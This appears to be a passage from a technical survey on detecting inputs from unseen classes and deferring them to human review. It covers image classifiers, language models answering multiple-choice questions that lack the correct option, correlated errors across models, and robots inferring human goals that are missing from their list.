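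A network can confidently mislabel an unseen class that, to people, looks nothing like the assigned class. Li, Lu and colleagues trained another small network on cars and trucks, and it labelled dogs "truck" with about the same confidence as real trucks. Dogs are a far class for this network by the definition used so far, but its outputs don't show that.

To find out how much of the error comes from the features themselves, the researchers took four networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and trained a linear classifier, which serves as an oracle, to separate known-class features from unseen-class features. The oracle is trained on examples of both, but a real detector never has the unseen-class examples, so the oracle's score estimates the best that any detector could do with those features. On ImageNet-OOD, the hardest test, even the oracle could not separate the two cleanly. The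 researchers call the remaining error irreducible, which slightly overstates the result, because a linear classifier can draw only flat boundaries and a curved boundary might separate some of the features that a flat one cannot.

The oracle also did much better than real detectors, so the features often contain useful information that the detectors do not use. Most features are irrelevant to any particular unseen class, and they add noise to the distance. Suppose an unseen class differs from a known class by three standard deviations in one feature. A detector that uses only that feature, and accepts 95% of known-class inputs, accepts 15% of the unseen class. If the detector also uses 99 independent features in which the two classes do not differ, and still accepts 95% of known-class inputs, it accepts about 84% of the unseen class.

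When Li, Lu and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that best separated known from unseen images, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But for one network, the 32 combinations that were best for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and wild species. We would need to know the unseen class in advance to choose the right features.

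### Stripes, ambiguity and a Bayesian last layer

ImageNet networks label many images of striped patterns in the textures collection with high confidence. Li, Lu and colleagues found that every score derived from the network's outputs did about as well as chance at separating these images from known-class images. Confidence can also be low on known classes. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label fits and the network's confidence is appropriately low. When Li, Lu and colleagues compared only those photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was around 0.6. Across 14 networks and three collections of unseen classes, a threshold on the top probability had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%.

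Li, Lu and colleagues tested whether a better measure of epistemic uncertainty, from a Bayesian last layer, would detect unseen classes. They trained a final layer on fixed features from an ImageNet network to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. They kept a probability distribution over all the weight settings that fit the data, rather than a single best setting, and averaged the predictions.

As they added training data, the distribution narrowed and detection of unseen classes got worse, approaching the result for a single network. In their thought experiment, unlimited data from the known classes would remove all doubt about the weights. If epistemic uncertainty measured novelty, it would follow that there were no unseen classes left.

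These detection scores show the loss of disagreement that Young proved for other models. The test is limited evidence about ordinary ensembles because every setting of the last layer uses the same features, as in the sub-ensembles that scored 0.50 on CIFAR-10. Separately trained networks can differ in what they compute.

### Repairs that need examples of the unknown

Adding distance and confidence scores might help if they fail on different inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues tested this with Hybrid-Add, which normalises a Mahalanobis score and a confidence score and sums them. The sum beat either score alone on textures for some networks, but had no clear advantage on wild species or ImageNet-OOD. When a dog's features match a cat's, the confidence computed from those features matches too, so adding the scores cannot help.

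Another repair trains the network with an extra "other" label. In one experiment, the known classes were two from CIFAR-100, keyboards and porcupines, the "other" examples were pictures of cups and skyscrapers, and the test images came from the remaining classes. The "other" label worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups. It worked badly for hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups or skyscrapers. The unseen classes that need catching are those close to the known ones, and the label catches them only if its training examples happen to resemble them.

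Outlier exposure, which trains a network to be unsure about a set of extra images, improved detection on most of the collections of unseen classes tested, but not on handwritten digits. It also reduced the network's accuracy by more than 10% on known classes in altered form, such as blurred photographs or photographs from another source. A system trained this way would refuse or mislabel many images that the plain network gets right.

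A generative model seems a more principled choice, since it learns the density of the training data directly and can flag inputs where the density is low. Li, Lu and colleagues answer with a small example. Let known-class inputs be normally distributed around 0 with variance 1, and unseen-class inputs around 2 with the same variance. A generative model centred on 0 is a perfect model of the known class. It flags inputs far from 0 on either side, and its AUROC works out at

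$$\Phi(\sqrt2)^2 + \Phi(-\sqrt2)^2 \approx 0.86,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A terrible model, centred far out to the left, ranks inputs simply by how far right they are, and its AUROC is $\Phi(\sqrt2) \approx 0.92$. So the better model is the worse detector. Of course, the terrible model works only because the unseen class happens to lie on the right. If it lay around −2, the same model would score 0.08. The example demonstrates that a good density model need not be the best detector, but it gives no reason to prefer a bad one.

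Their tests on real images support the same conclusion. They modeled the features of an ImageNet network with one normal distribution per class, as the Mahalanobis distance does. As they deliberately made the covariance less accurate, the model fit known-class images worse but detected ImageNet-OOD steadily better. They also used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet to score images by how well it could restore them from noisy versions. It detected wild species fairly well but failed badly on textures, many of which it could restore accurately without having trained on them.

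Deep generative models sometimes give unfamiliar images a higher density than their own training images, and poor fitting may be part of the cause. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) attribute these well-known cases to errors in the models' density estimates. They also prove that no method can guarantee better results than chance without some assumption about the unseen data, which agrees with the impossibility results of Fang and colleagues.

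That theorem also bears on the conclusion of Li, Lu and colleagues, who want detectors that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, this requires the density of unseen-class inputs. In the worked example, two guesses at that density, an even spread and a tight cluster, led to opposite conclusions about the same points. Li, Lu and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that existing scores measure something other than this probability, but it can't be estimated from known-class data.

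### Familiar features and better classifiers

Detectors based on a network's output scores often work fairly well, while outlier detection on features often works worse. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that the successful scores reflect the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. An image of an unseen class usually lacks the shapes and textures that the network has learned to respond to, so its scores are low for every class, and a detector can use this to flag the image.

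The hypothesis predicts that such detectors will accept a photograph of a familiar object next to an unfamiliar one, because the familiar object raises the scores. It also predicts that they will accept an unseen class that has all the features of a known class plus one of its own, such as the letter "I" with its serifs.

Converting scores to probabilities can do harm because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. An image with scores of 10 and 4 for two labels gets a top probability of 0.998, and so does an image with scores of 6 and 0. The second image has much weaker evidence for its label, but only the raw score shows it. Bendale and Boult noticed something similar in 2015. An image from an unseen class close to a known one sometimes had the known class's usual pattern of scores at a lower overall level. This was one reason they also kept a threshold on the final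 probability.

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that a classifier's ability to reject unseen classes correlates strongly with its accuracy on known ones, across training methods and types of network. They raised the accuracy of ordinary classifiers, used the highest raw score to detect unseen classes, and equalled or beat specialised methods on several standard tests.

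The two findings are consistent because a more accurate network has usually learned more features, so fewer unseen classes share all the features of a known one. The classes that still do are the near ones. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap". It arranges unseen classes by the number of steps between them and the known classes in a tree of labels, and points out that networks tend to mistake the closest ones for known classes with high confidence.

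In 2025, Li, Lu and colleagues ran a larger test of Vaze and colleagues' finding, with 54 networks. Accuracy on ImageNet and detection of ImageNet-OOD rose together, roughly linearly, up to about 75% accuracy. Beyond that, detection varied more and depended on the pre-training data. With the highest raw score as the detector, FPR@95 was 84.6% for a small network trained only on ImageNet and 44.8% for DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large network trained on internet-scale data.

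That is a real improvement, but some of it may not come from detecting unseen classes. The images in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that several of the best networks had trained on before their final training on the 1,000 known classes. Those networks' detection scores rose sharply while their accuracy hardly changed. The test classes were not in their final list of labels, but had been in their earlier training data. Even with the largest network, the oracle's irreducible error on ImageNet-OOD was above 5%. Near classes also remained hard for the pre-trained ImageNet networks in the 2026 *probly* benchmark.

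### Skin conditions, fungi, insects and network traffic

Most of these tests create unseen classes by holding out some labels from a curated image dataset, but in some applications unseen classes arise naturally.

Skin photographs are one setting where unseen classes arise, because most skin conditions are rare. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021) treats 26 common conditions as known, including acne, eczema, psoriasis and melanoma, and holds out many others. Several held-out conditions are closely related to known ones. Post-inflammatory hypopigmentation, a lightening of the skin after inflammation, is held out, while the corresponding darkening, hyperpigmentation, is known. Venous stasis ulcer is also held out, though it can follow from stasis dermatitis, which is known. Two forms of hair loss are known, but trichotillomania, in which people pull out their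 own hair, is not. A classifier that has learned to recognize hair loss by patches of missing hair could easily give trichotillomania a confident wrong label, and the difference matters for treatment.

*FungiTastic* (Picek, Janoušková and colleagues, 2024) contains about 350,000 observations of 6,000 fungal species, collected over twenty years, with expert labels and DNA sequencing for part of the test set. One of its standard tasks is open-set classification. Rare species make this task difficult. *Improving Fungi Prototype Representations for Few-Shot Classification* (2025) reports that about 20% of confirmed observations, some 20,000, belong to rare or poorly recorded species, which are often missing from training sets.

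The 2025 edition of FungiCLEF, an annual competition on this kind of data, tests rare species but not unseen ones. Entrants rank species from a given set and can't answer "none of these", so the results measure how well a system copes with few examples, not whether it can refuse. The organisers had framed the 2022 edition as an open-set problem, and their reports on the next two editions turn to errors that differ in severity. Severity matters here because mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one can kill, while the opposite mistake only wastes a meal.

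The survey of stream insects that motivated Liu and colleagues' guarantee poses a similar problem. *A Representation Analysis of Image Anomaly Detection* (Dietterich, 2021) describes how biologists collect specimens with a net and photograph them in the laboratory. A classifier then sorts them into 54 classes that interest the US Environmental Protection Agency, with an accuracy of about 90%, which doesn't account for the other species in the net.

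For *Fine-grained TLS services classification with reject option*, Luxemburk and Čejka (2022) recorded two weeks of encrypted connections on the Czech research network, which has about half a million users. They trained a neural network to identify a connection's web service from packet sizes, directions and timing. With 100 services known and 91 held out, they compared three detectors, each set to raise false alarms on 5% of known-service traffic.

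- A threshold on the top probability caught 75% of the unseen traffic.
- An "energy" score, the logarithm of the sum of $e^{a_k}$ over all labels, caught 88%. Unlike the top probability, it falls when all the raw scores are low.
- A gradient score caught 91.94%. It treats the predicted label as correct and measures how much the network's weights would change if it trained on that input. The change is usually smaller for inputs like the training data.

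So the unseen services were much easier to detect than near classes of images, partly because Luxemburk and Čejka kept all services of one company on the same side of the split between known and unknown classes. The network was never tested on an unknown Mozilla service after learning other Mozilla services, for example. They consider that case unrealistic, but a company that launches a new service is a realistic source of an unseen class, and that class would probably be a near one.

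### Whether the two kinds of detector miss the same inputs

Dietterich (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, lists four threats to a competent classifier. An input may be ambiguous between two classes, lie where training labels are noisy, lie where training examples are few, or belong to a class absent from training. Disagreement among models can reveal a shortage of examples and may detect some of the ambiguity. Unseen classes are a separate problem, so different detectors may suit different threats.

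Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, tested this with 16 detectors. They generated ambiguous inputs because standard test sets have so few. Of the 300 MNIST test images on which a classifier was least certain, they judged only 18 to be possibly ambiguous. Their generator produces images that lie between two classes, such as a shape that could be either of two digits, with a probability for each label. They then measured how well the detectors caught these images, corrupted and adversarial images, and invalid images, which have no correct label. The detectors that were best on ambiguous inputs did worse on the other kinds, and vice versa. Thresholds on the top probability, for example, were good at detecting ambiguity.

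This supports using two detectors when both kinds of input occur. It is weaker evidence that two detectors catch different unseen-class inputs, and the evidence on that question is mixed. In Stoica and colleagues' table, nearest neighbours are better on textures and confidence is better on near classes, so each can help on a mixture of the two. Hybrid-Add shows that the gain can quickly disappear when both scores depend on the same features.

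In *Known Meets Unknown*, a paper on industrial control systems, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained one network on half the classes in each of three collections of network traffic. They made seven to nine copies of it with random noise added to the weights, averaged the copies' predictions, and measured how far the average had moved from the original prediction. It moved more for known classes than for unseen ones, so they label an input as unseen when the movement is small. The usual rule of deferring inputs with a large movement would have sent known-class traffic to a person and accepted the unseen classes.

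There are two reasons for caution. The copies are noisy versions of one network, not an ensemble of separately trained networks. The method also averages the copies first, so changes in opposite directions cancel, and a small average change may hide disagreement among the copies. Zhao and colleagues expect the outputs for unseen classes to fluctuate around zero change.

Used alone, the small movement gave an accuracy of about 72% and 73% on two of the collections and 99.65% on the third. Zhao and colleagues then treated the inputs flagged this way as examples of "unseen", trained a classifier to separate them from the known-class training data, and repeated the step with a decision tree. Accuracy on the first two collections rose to 99.96% and 95.27%. They set the thresholds with validation data that included a fifth of the unseen-class examples, which a deployed system would not have. The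 method also needs a batch of unlabelled inputs in which some unseen-class examples stand out and can help find the rest.

### What deferral costs

FPR@95 and AUROC do not account for how many inputs come from known and unseen classes. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, 200 of them from unseen classes. A threshold that accepts 95% of known-class inputs sends the other 5%, or 490 inputs, to a person. With Stoica and colleagues' FPR@95 of 44.26% on digits, the system also sends about 111 unseen-class inputs to a person, but accepts about 89 and gives them a wrong label.

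The person therefore reviews about 601 cases, and fewer than one in five is from an unseen class. The 89 unseen-class inputs that the system accepts make up just under 1% of all accepted inputs, compared with 2% if it deferred nothing. The next table repeats the calculation with other results from this section.

| Test | FPR@95 | Unseen inputs accepted, of 200 | Share of reviewed cases that are unseen |
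|---|---|---|---|
| Web services, gradient score (Luxemburk and Čejka) | 8.1% | 16 | 27% |
| Textures, nearest neighbour (Stoica and colleagues) | 24.5% | 49 | 24% |
| Digits 6 to 9, counterfactual distance (Stoica and colleagues) | 44.3% | 89 | 19% |
| Near ImageNet classes, nearest neighbour (Stoica and colleagues) | 73.9% | 148 | 10% |

Every row has the same 490 unnecessary reviews because the threshold fixes that number. In practice it may grow. Luxemburk and Čejka set their threshold on the first week of traffic, and in the second week it rejected about 6.5% of known-service connections instead of 5%, because the services' traffic had changed. On 9,800 known-class inputs that is 637 reviews, or 147 more. At the higher rejection rate, the number of unseen inputs accepted also fell from 16 to 12. Each additional unseen input caught therefore required about 35 more reviews, which is worthwhile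 only if one wrong label is worse than 35 extra reviews.

The share of unseen inputs matters at least as much. Luxemburk and Čejka's 200 services account for 45% of the comparable connections on their network. If the other 55% behaved like the held-out services, the system would accept about 443 connections from unseen services out of every 10,000 it received, or 9% of everything it accepted. It would also send more than 5,000 to a person, too many to review by hand.

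Adding an ensemble to the digit detector lets the system defer an input if the detector flags it or the ensemble members disagree. This example assumes that the members vote unanimously on 95% of known-class inputs and 40% of unseen-class inputs, in line with the estimates for CIFAR-10 ensembles. If the two tests err independently, only 35 of the 200 unseen inputs pass, and the person reviews about 956 known-class inputs instead of 490, or about nine more reviews for each additional unseen input caught. If the detector instead passes every unseen input that gets a unanimous vote, 80 still pass, and each additional catch requires about 55 more reviews.

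Someone who can review that many inputs could also lower the detector's threshold and do without the ensemble. The two tests may miss the same inputs, because when a network takes dogs for cats, the similarity in features that hides the dogs from the detector also leads the ensemble members to agree on the wrong label. Anyone who combines the tests should therefore count how many held-out inputs pass both, and compare that with the number that pass a single detector set to send equally many known-class inputs to the reviewer.

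## Experiments: language models offered a list of answers that lacks the right one

A multiple-choice question is a classification task whose labels are the answer options. If we delete the correct option and give the question to a language model, every remaining label is wrong, as it is for a digit classifier that receives the letter "I". Unlike the classifier, a language model may be able to detect that no option is correct and decline to choose.

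### Agreement among a model's own answers

A language model usually picks each next word at random, according to probabilities it computes, so the same question can produce different answers on different attempts. Self-consistency means asking several times and taking the most common answer. Many systems also use the share of matching answers as a measure of confidence, much as disagreement-based deferral uses an ensemble's votes.

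Answers in free text rarely match word for word. Semantic entropy sorts them into groups with the same meaning and computes

$$H = -\sum_s p_s \log_2 p_s,$$

where $p_s$ is the share of answers in group $s$. If eight of ten answers name Canberra as the capital of Australia and two name Sydney, $H$ is 0.72 bits. If all ten name Sydney, $H$ is 0, just as it would be if all ten named Canberra. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes this weakness: when the samples share one wrong meaning, the error looks reliable.

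*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 random samples all have the same meaning as the answer the model gives when it always takes the most probable next word. Semantic entropy detects these errors slightly worse than guessing would. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites an AUROC of 0.46 for them, compared with 0.88 for errors on which the samples differ.

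Repeated samples from one language model all come from one hypothesis, so they can't show what a different hypothesis would answer. The disagreement score $D$ used for image classifiers can, if we compute it from the answers of several models. If each model always repeats its own answer, the entropy within each is zero, and only $D$ can reveal that at least one of them is wrong.

### Questions with the correct option removed

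In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct option from ten-option maths questions in MMLU-Pro, a standard test for language models. They first discarded 119 questions that had a faulty answer key or a second correct option, which left 1,118. A model could choose one of the nine remaining options or abstain, and was instructed to abstain if none was correct. It lost one point for a wrong choice and none for abstaining.

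The table gives averages over three runs. The last column covers only the questions the model answered correctly all three times with the full list.

| Model | Accuracy, full list | Chose a wrong option after removal | Same, on questions it had reliably solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | 11.0% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
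| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 96.5% | 16.2% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 94.1% | 18.9% | 15.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 31.0% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

The figure for Qwen3-8B is less certain because about a quarter of its responses were incomplete or had no usable answer, and the rates exclude them.

The last column shows that lack of knowledge explains few of these errors. In one example, GPT-5-mini correctly computed the sum of an infinite series as 1.58198, noted that 1.618 was the closest option, and chose it. Another question is equivalent to finding how large a group must be to guarantee that it contains either three people who all know one another or two who are strangers. GPT-5-mini found the correct answer, 3. Since 3 was not an option, it recalled a better-known version of the puzzle, with three strangers instead of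 two, and chose that version's answer, 6.

Guessing could be rational under the scoring rule. A correct choice would earn four points, so choosing an option raises the expected score if the model gives it more than a 20% chance of being right, perhaps because the question may contain a misprint. Kim and Jung varied the penalty from half a point to two points, which moves this break-even chance from 11% to 33%. GPT-5-mini's rate on reliably solved questions stayed between 12.8% and 13.2%, so it probably wasn't making this calculation.

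The wording of the instructions mattered much more. When the prompt gave the scoring rule but did not mention that every option might be wrong, Gemini 3 Flash's rate on reliably solved questions rose from 9.1% to 31.2%. The higher figure is probably the better guide to practice, since people who leave out the right answer by accident won't warn the model.

Maths may also be an easier case because a model can check each option against its own calculation. On 340 questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option 46.5% of the time and Qwen3-8B 40.3%. Kim and Jung caution that the two question sets differ in other ways, including the number of options.

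Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which made that the correct choice. They used 13,346 questions from MMLU, an older test with four options per question, and another 950 from a private set of university entrance exams. On the English MMLU questions, accuracy fell from 89% to 65% for o3-mini, from 84% to 58% for GPT-4o and from 86% to 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For GPT-3.5-Turbo it fell from 66% to 9%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

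Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that the models had learned from exam questions that "none of the others" is usually a wrong option. By contrast, an image classifier given a "none of these" label has no training examples with that label. In either case, adding the option doesn't ensure that a model uses it correctly.

The results depend on how closely the remaining options resemble the missing one, as they do for near and far unseen classes. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) removes every correct option from a list and adds "none of the above". When the remaining options were random ones from elsewhere in the dataset, the models selected "none of the above" for 93% to 100% of the lists. When they were the question's own wrong options, the rate was 79% to 88% on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, and 7% to 37% on a set of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Without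 "none of the above", the models' mean confidence in a wrong answer was 0.49 to 0.71 on HotpotQA and 0.74 to 0.87 on the court cases, so a moderate confidence threshold would let many of these answers through.

### How often models share a wrong answer

None of these papers reports whether repeated samples or different models chose the same wrong option. Kim and Jung ran each model three times but give only the rates, and Sánchez Salido and colleagues collected one answer per question. The evidence on shared errors comes from ordinary questions, where models miss a correct option that is on the list.

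*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on two public leaderboards and counted how often their answers matched when both were wrong. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their makers and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a different measure of similarity.

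In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) made a smaller comparison on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. Althoubi measured agreement within one model by sampling each question eight times and computing the chance that two wrong samples match. If six samples are wrong, with five choosing C and one choosing B, that chance is (5 × 4)/(6 × 5), or 67%.

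| Comparison | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of 71 models, 14,042 questions, four options | 60% | 33% |
| Pairs of 349 models, 12,032 questions, mostly ten options | 42% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 14 questions, four options | 71% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7, 12 questions, four options | 50% | 27% |
| Samples of Qwen3-32B with reasoning, four options | 74% | 33% |
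| Samples of Qwen3-32B with reasoning, ten options | 77% | about 11% |

The chance figures assume that a wrong model picks among the wrong options at random, except in the two rows from Ding, which account for each model's tendency to favour certain letters. Those two rows are based on very few questions, and the Opus result is not statistically significant. Ding also notes that some questions may have faulty answer keys, in which case models that agree on a "wrong" answer may be right.

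Reasoning, in which the model writes out its working before it answers, made its errors more alike. With reasoning switched off, the same Qwen3-32B gave matching wrong answers 61% of the time on four options and 59% on ten. But the model also made fewer errors with reasoning, so reasoning did not clearly make majority voting worse overall.

A model can be very consistent and still often be wrong. Ding analysed runs in which students drew 50 samples per question. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of its GPQA results, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. Part of the agreement came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer for only 56% of the questions.

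Most of the rest may come from one attractive wrong option per question. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) finds that a fixed preference among each question's options reproduces most of the agreement among wrong answers from the GPT-4.1 family. Such preferences may not be unique to one family. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

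### When a second model exposes the error

A second model helps when its errors differ from the first model's, as they often do in programming. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) measure this with ensemble semantic entropy in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*.

1. Ask each of two models for several programs that solve the same problem.
2. Run all the programs on the same test inputs, and group those that produce identical outputs.
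3. Average the two models' shares of each group, and compute the entropy of the result.

In their example, Qwen3-8B wrote three programs with the same mistake, so its semantic entropy was zero. GLM4-9B wrote two programs that shared a different mistake. Each model put all its probability on one group, so averaging the two models gives each group a share of one half. The entropy is then 1 bit, all of it from disagreement between the models. Neither model had solved the problem, but a system that defers on high entropy would have sent it to a person.

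Wei and colleagues also checked how common this is on easy programming problems. They drew six programs per problem and kept the problems on which at least three were wrong. At least five of the six programs had the same wrong behaviour on 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. When three programs came from each model, this happened on 6% of problems. A group of five must include programs from both models, so 6% is roughly how often the two made the same mistake.

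The gain carried over to deferral. At a threshold that let through 5% of the wrong solutions, using entropy from Qwen3-8B alone accepted 40% of the correct ones, and using entropy from the pair accepted 72%. But the gain depends on which models are paired. Adding a smaller model from the same family to gpt-oss-120B did not strengthen the correlation between entropy and correctness.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) instead has the second model read the first model's answer, and flags the answer if the second model gives its words a low probability. The second model doesn't have to generate its own answer, but the method would miss an error that both models give a high probability.

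### Combining the two kinds of result

No published study appears to have removed the correct option and then counted how often samples or models choose the same wrong one, but separate results allow a rough estimate. After removal, GPT-5 chose a wrong option on 11.6% of the maths questions and Claude Sonnet 5 on 20.7%. Both would choose a wrong option on 2.4% of the questions if these failures were independent, and on 11.6% if Claude failed wherever GPT-5 did. If they chose the same wrong option in 42% of those cases, the average for shared errors on mostly ten-option questions, they would agree on a wrong option on 1% to 5% of all the questions. A system that deferred whenever either model abstained or their answers differed would accept those wrong answers and defer on the rest.

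If the models could not abstain, both would be wrong on every question, and under the same assumption they would agree on about 42% of the questions, or 60% if the questions originally had four options. The ensembles of five image networks agreed unanimously on a similar share of unseen-class images, an estimated 30% to 45%, although two models agree more easily than five.

These estimates could be too high because the 42% comes from questions that both models got wrong with the correct option available, and such questions probably have an unusually tempting wrong option. Removing the correct option also makes models fail on questions they can otherwise solve, where no other option may be especially tempting. The estimates could be too low if different models share a habit, such as choosing the nearest number, that leads them to the same option. Repeating Kim and Jung's experiment and recording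 which option each run chose would show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

### Answers in free text

Unlike a digit classifier, which has never learned what an "I" is and has no output for it, GPT-5-mini had computed the missing number and written it down before choosing another from the list. A system could therefore ask for an answer before showing the options, then check whether the list contains it. This would have caught both of Kim and Jung's examples.

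Models seem more likely to decline when the prompt does not list options. *VisionTrap* (2025) tests a related but different problem, in which the question has no answer for the image shown. GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions in one category when the prompt listed options and 89% when it did not. Some of this increase may be a general shift towards refusing. LLaVA, an open model, went from answering every question to declining every question, so its refusals gave no information about any particular image.

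Answering in free text also can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. *Semantic Energy* points out that entropy reflects real uncertainty only if the model's training covered all the possible responses. If a legal model has never encountered a new statute, it hasn't learned the correct answer, and the list doesn't contain it either. Its samples may agree on the old rule whether or not it sees the options, and another model trained on the same texts will probably agree too.

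## When the missing class is a goal: robots, game agents and a road accident

A robot that helps people has to work out what they want, and it can do this in much the same way that a classifier chooses a label. The designer gives the robot a goal space, which is a list of the goals a person might have. Each goal is a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour. The robot watches the person and gives each goal a probability according to how well it fits their behaviour. If the person's real goal is not in the goal space, realizability fails, as it does when a digit classifier receives the letter "I".

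Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, separate two kinds of doubt. A robot can be unsure which goal on its list is right, or unsure whether any of them is. Many methods for learning goals keep a probability for each goal on the list, which covers only the first kind of doubt. As with a classifier's labels, any probability one goal loses goes to the others.

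### How a robot weighs goals

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, write each goal as a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. The cost of a movement $x$ is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as its distance from a table:

$$C_\theta(x) = \sum_i \theta_i\,\Phi_i(x).$$

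The weights $\theta$ define the goal. The robot assumes that people do not act perfectly but choose a movement more often the lower its cost:

$$P(x \mid \theta, \beta) = \frac{e^{-\beta C_\theta(x)}}{\sum_{x'} e^{-\beta C_\theta(x')}}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets how reliably people choose the best movement for their goal. At zero, every movement is equally likely whatever the goal, and at very high values people nearly always pick the best one. Most methods fix $\beta$ in advance. Bobu and colleagues infer it together with the goal and use it as a confidence parameter. If even the best-fitting goal on the list explains the person's behaviour only at a low $\beta$, the right goal is probably missing.

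Here is a small example with two goals, "stay close to the table" and "avoid the laptop", and three possible paths for a robot arm carrying a cup.

| Path | Cost under "close to the table" | Cost under "avoid the laptop" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Low, over the laptop | 0 | 1 |
| 2. High, around the laptop | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Medium height, near the laptop | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Suppose a person demonstrates path 3 because it keeps the cup away from her body, which neither goal accounts for. With $\beta$ fixed at 10, path 3 has a probability of 0.25% under the table goal and 0.012% under the laptop goal. Both are tiny, but Bayes' rule uses only their ratio and gives the table goal a probability of 95%. If we drew an ensemble of five goals at random from this distribution, all five would be the table goal 78% of the time, so a rule that defers on disagreement would usually not defer.

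Now let $\beta$ be either 0 or 10, equally likely at first. Path 3 has a probability of one third at $\beta = 0$, far more than under either goal at $\beta = 10$. The robot becomes 99.6% sure that $\beta$ is 0, and the two goals return to almost exactly 50% each. The robot can then ask the person what she meant.

### Demonstrations with a cup

Bobu and colleagues tested this on a seven-joint robot arm that carries a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The goal space had three features: how smoothly and slowly the arm moves, how close the cup stays to the table, and how far it stays from the laptop. Each feature's weight could be 0, 0.5 or 1, which gives 19 distinct goals when sets of weights in the same proportion count as one. The robot also considered nine values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 100. It approximated the sum in the denominator using 1,500 sampled paths.

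In simulation, Bobu and colleagues computed an ideal path for keeping the cup away from the person's body, which was not on the robot's list of features. The robot gave all 19 goals similar probabilities and put most of the weight on the lowest values of $\beta$. The researchers then asked 12 people to guide the arm by hand in four situations.

| What people tried to do | Goal on the robot's list? | What the robot inferred |
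|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | The right goal with high $\beta$, for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | No preferred goal, low $\beta$ |
| The same, with the person in another starting position | No | From some demonstrations, "avoid the laptop" with high $\beta$; from others, low $\beta$ |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | From one demonstration, no clear goal; from all 12 together, the right goal |

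The third situation is the closest parallel to the letter "I". Some paths that kept the cup away from the person's body also happened to keep it away from the laptop. For those paths, the robot assigned a wrong goal from its list with high confidence, and $\beta$ did not flag the error. Bobu and colleagues call this feature correlation and count it as a limitation of their method. They suggest that the robot may still do the task acceptably by pursuing the correlated goal, but that would work only while the laptop and the person stayed where they were.

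More demonstrations help only if they differ. In the small example above, if the person shows path 2 five times because it keeps the cup away from her, the robot becomes 99.6% sure that she wants to avoid the laptop. If one of the five is path 3 instead, the probability of the laptop goal drops to 51%, and $\beta$ is very probably 0. All 12 real demonstrations together also gave a low $\beta$, although the laptop goal remained the most probable by a small margin.

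The table task shows the opposite error. The cost function adds up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the ideal path lowers the cup immediately and keeps it low. People lowered it gradually, which looked like a poor attempt at the goal. Low confidence can mean either that the goal is missing or that the robot has a wrong model of how people act, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish the two.

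A larger goal space would not remove the difficulty, because the more goals a robot considers, the more likely it is that a wrong one fits any single demonstration. The robot then needs more varied evidence to rule out all the wrong goals.

### Corrections by pushing

People also correct robots by pushing them as they move. The usual learning rule compares the features of the robot's planned path, $x_R$, with those of the path after the push, $x_D$, and shifts the weights accordingly:

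$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,[\Phi(x_D) - \Phi(x_R)],$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. In the example from the 2018 paper, a person pushes the arm because she wants it further from her. The robot has no feature for that distance, but the push also changes the arm's height above the table, so the robot learns to move closer to the table.

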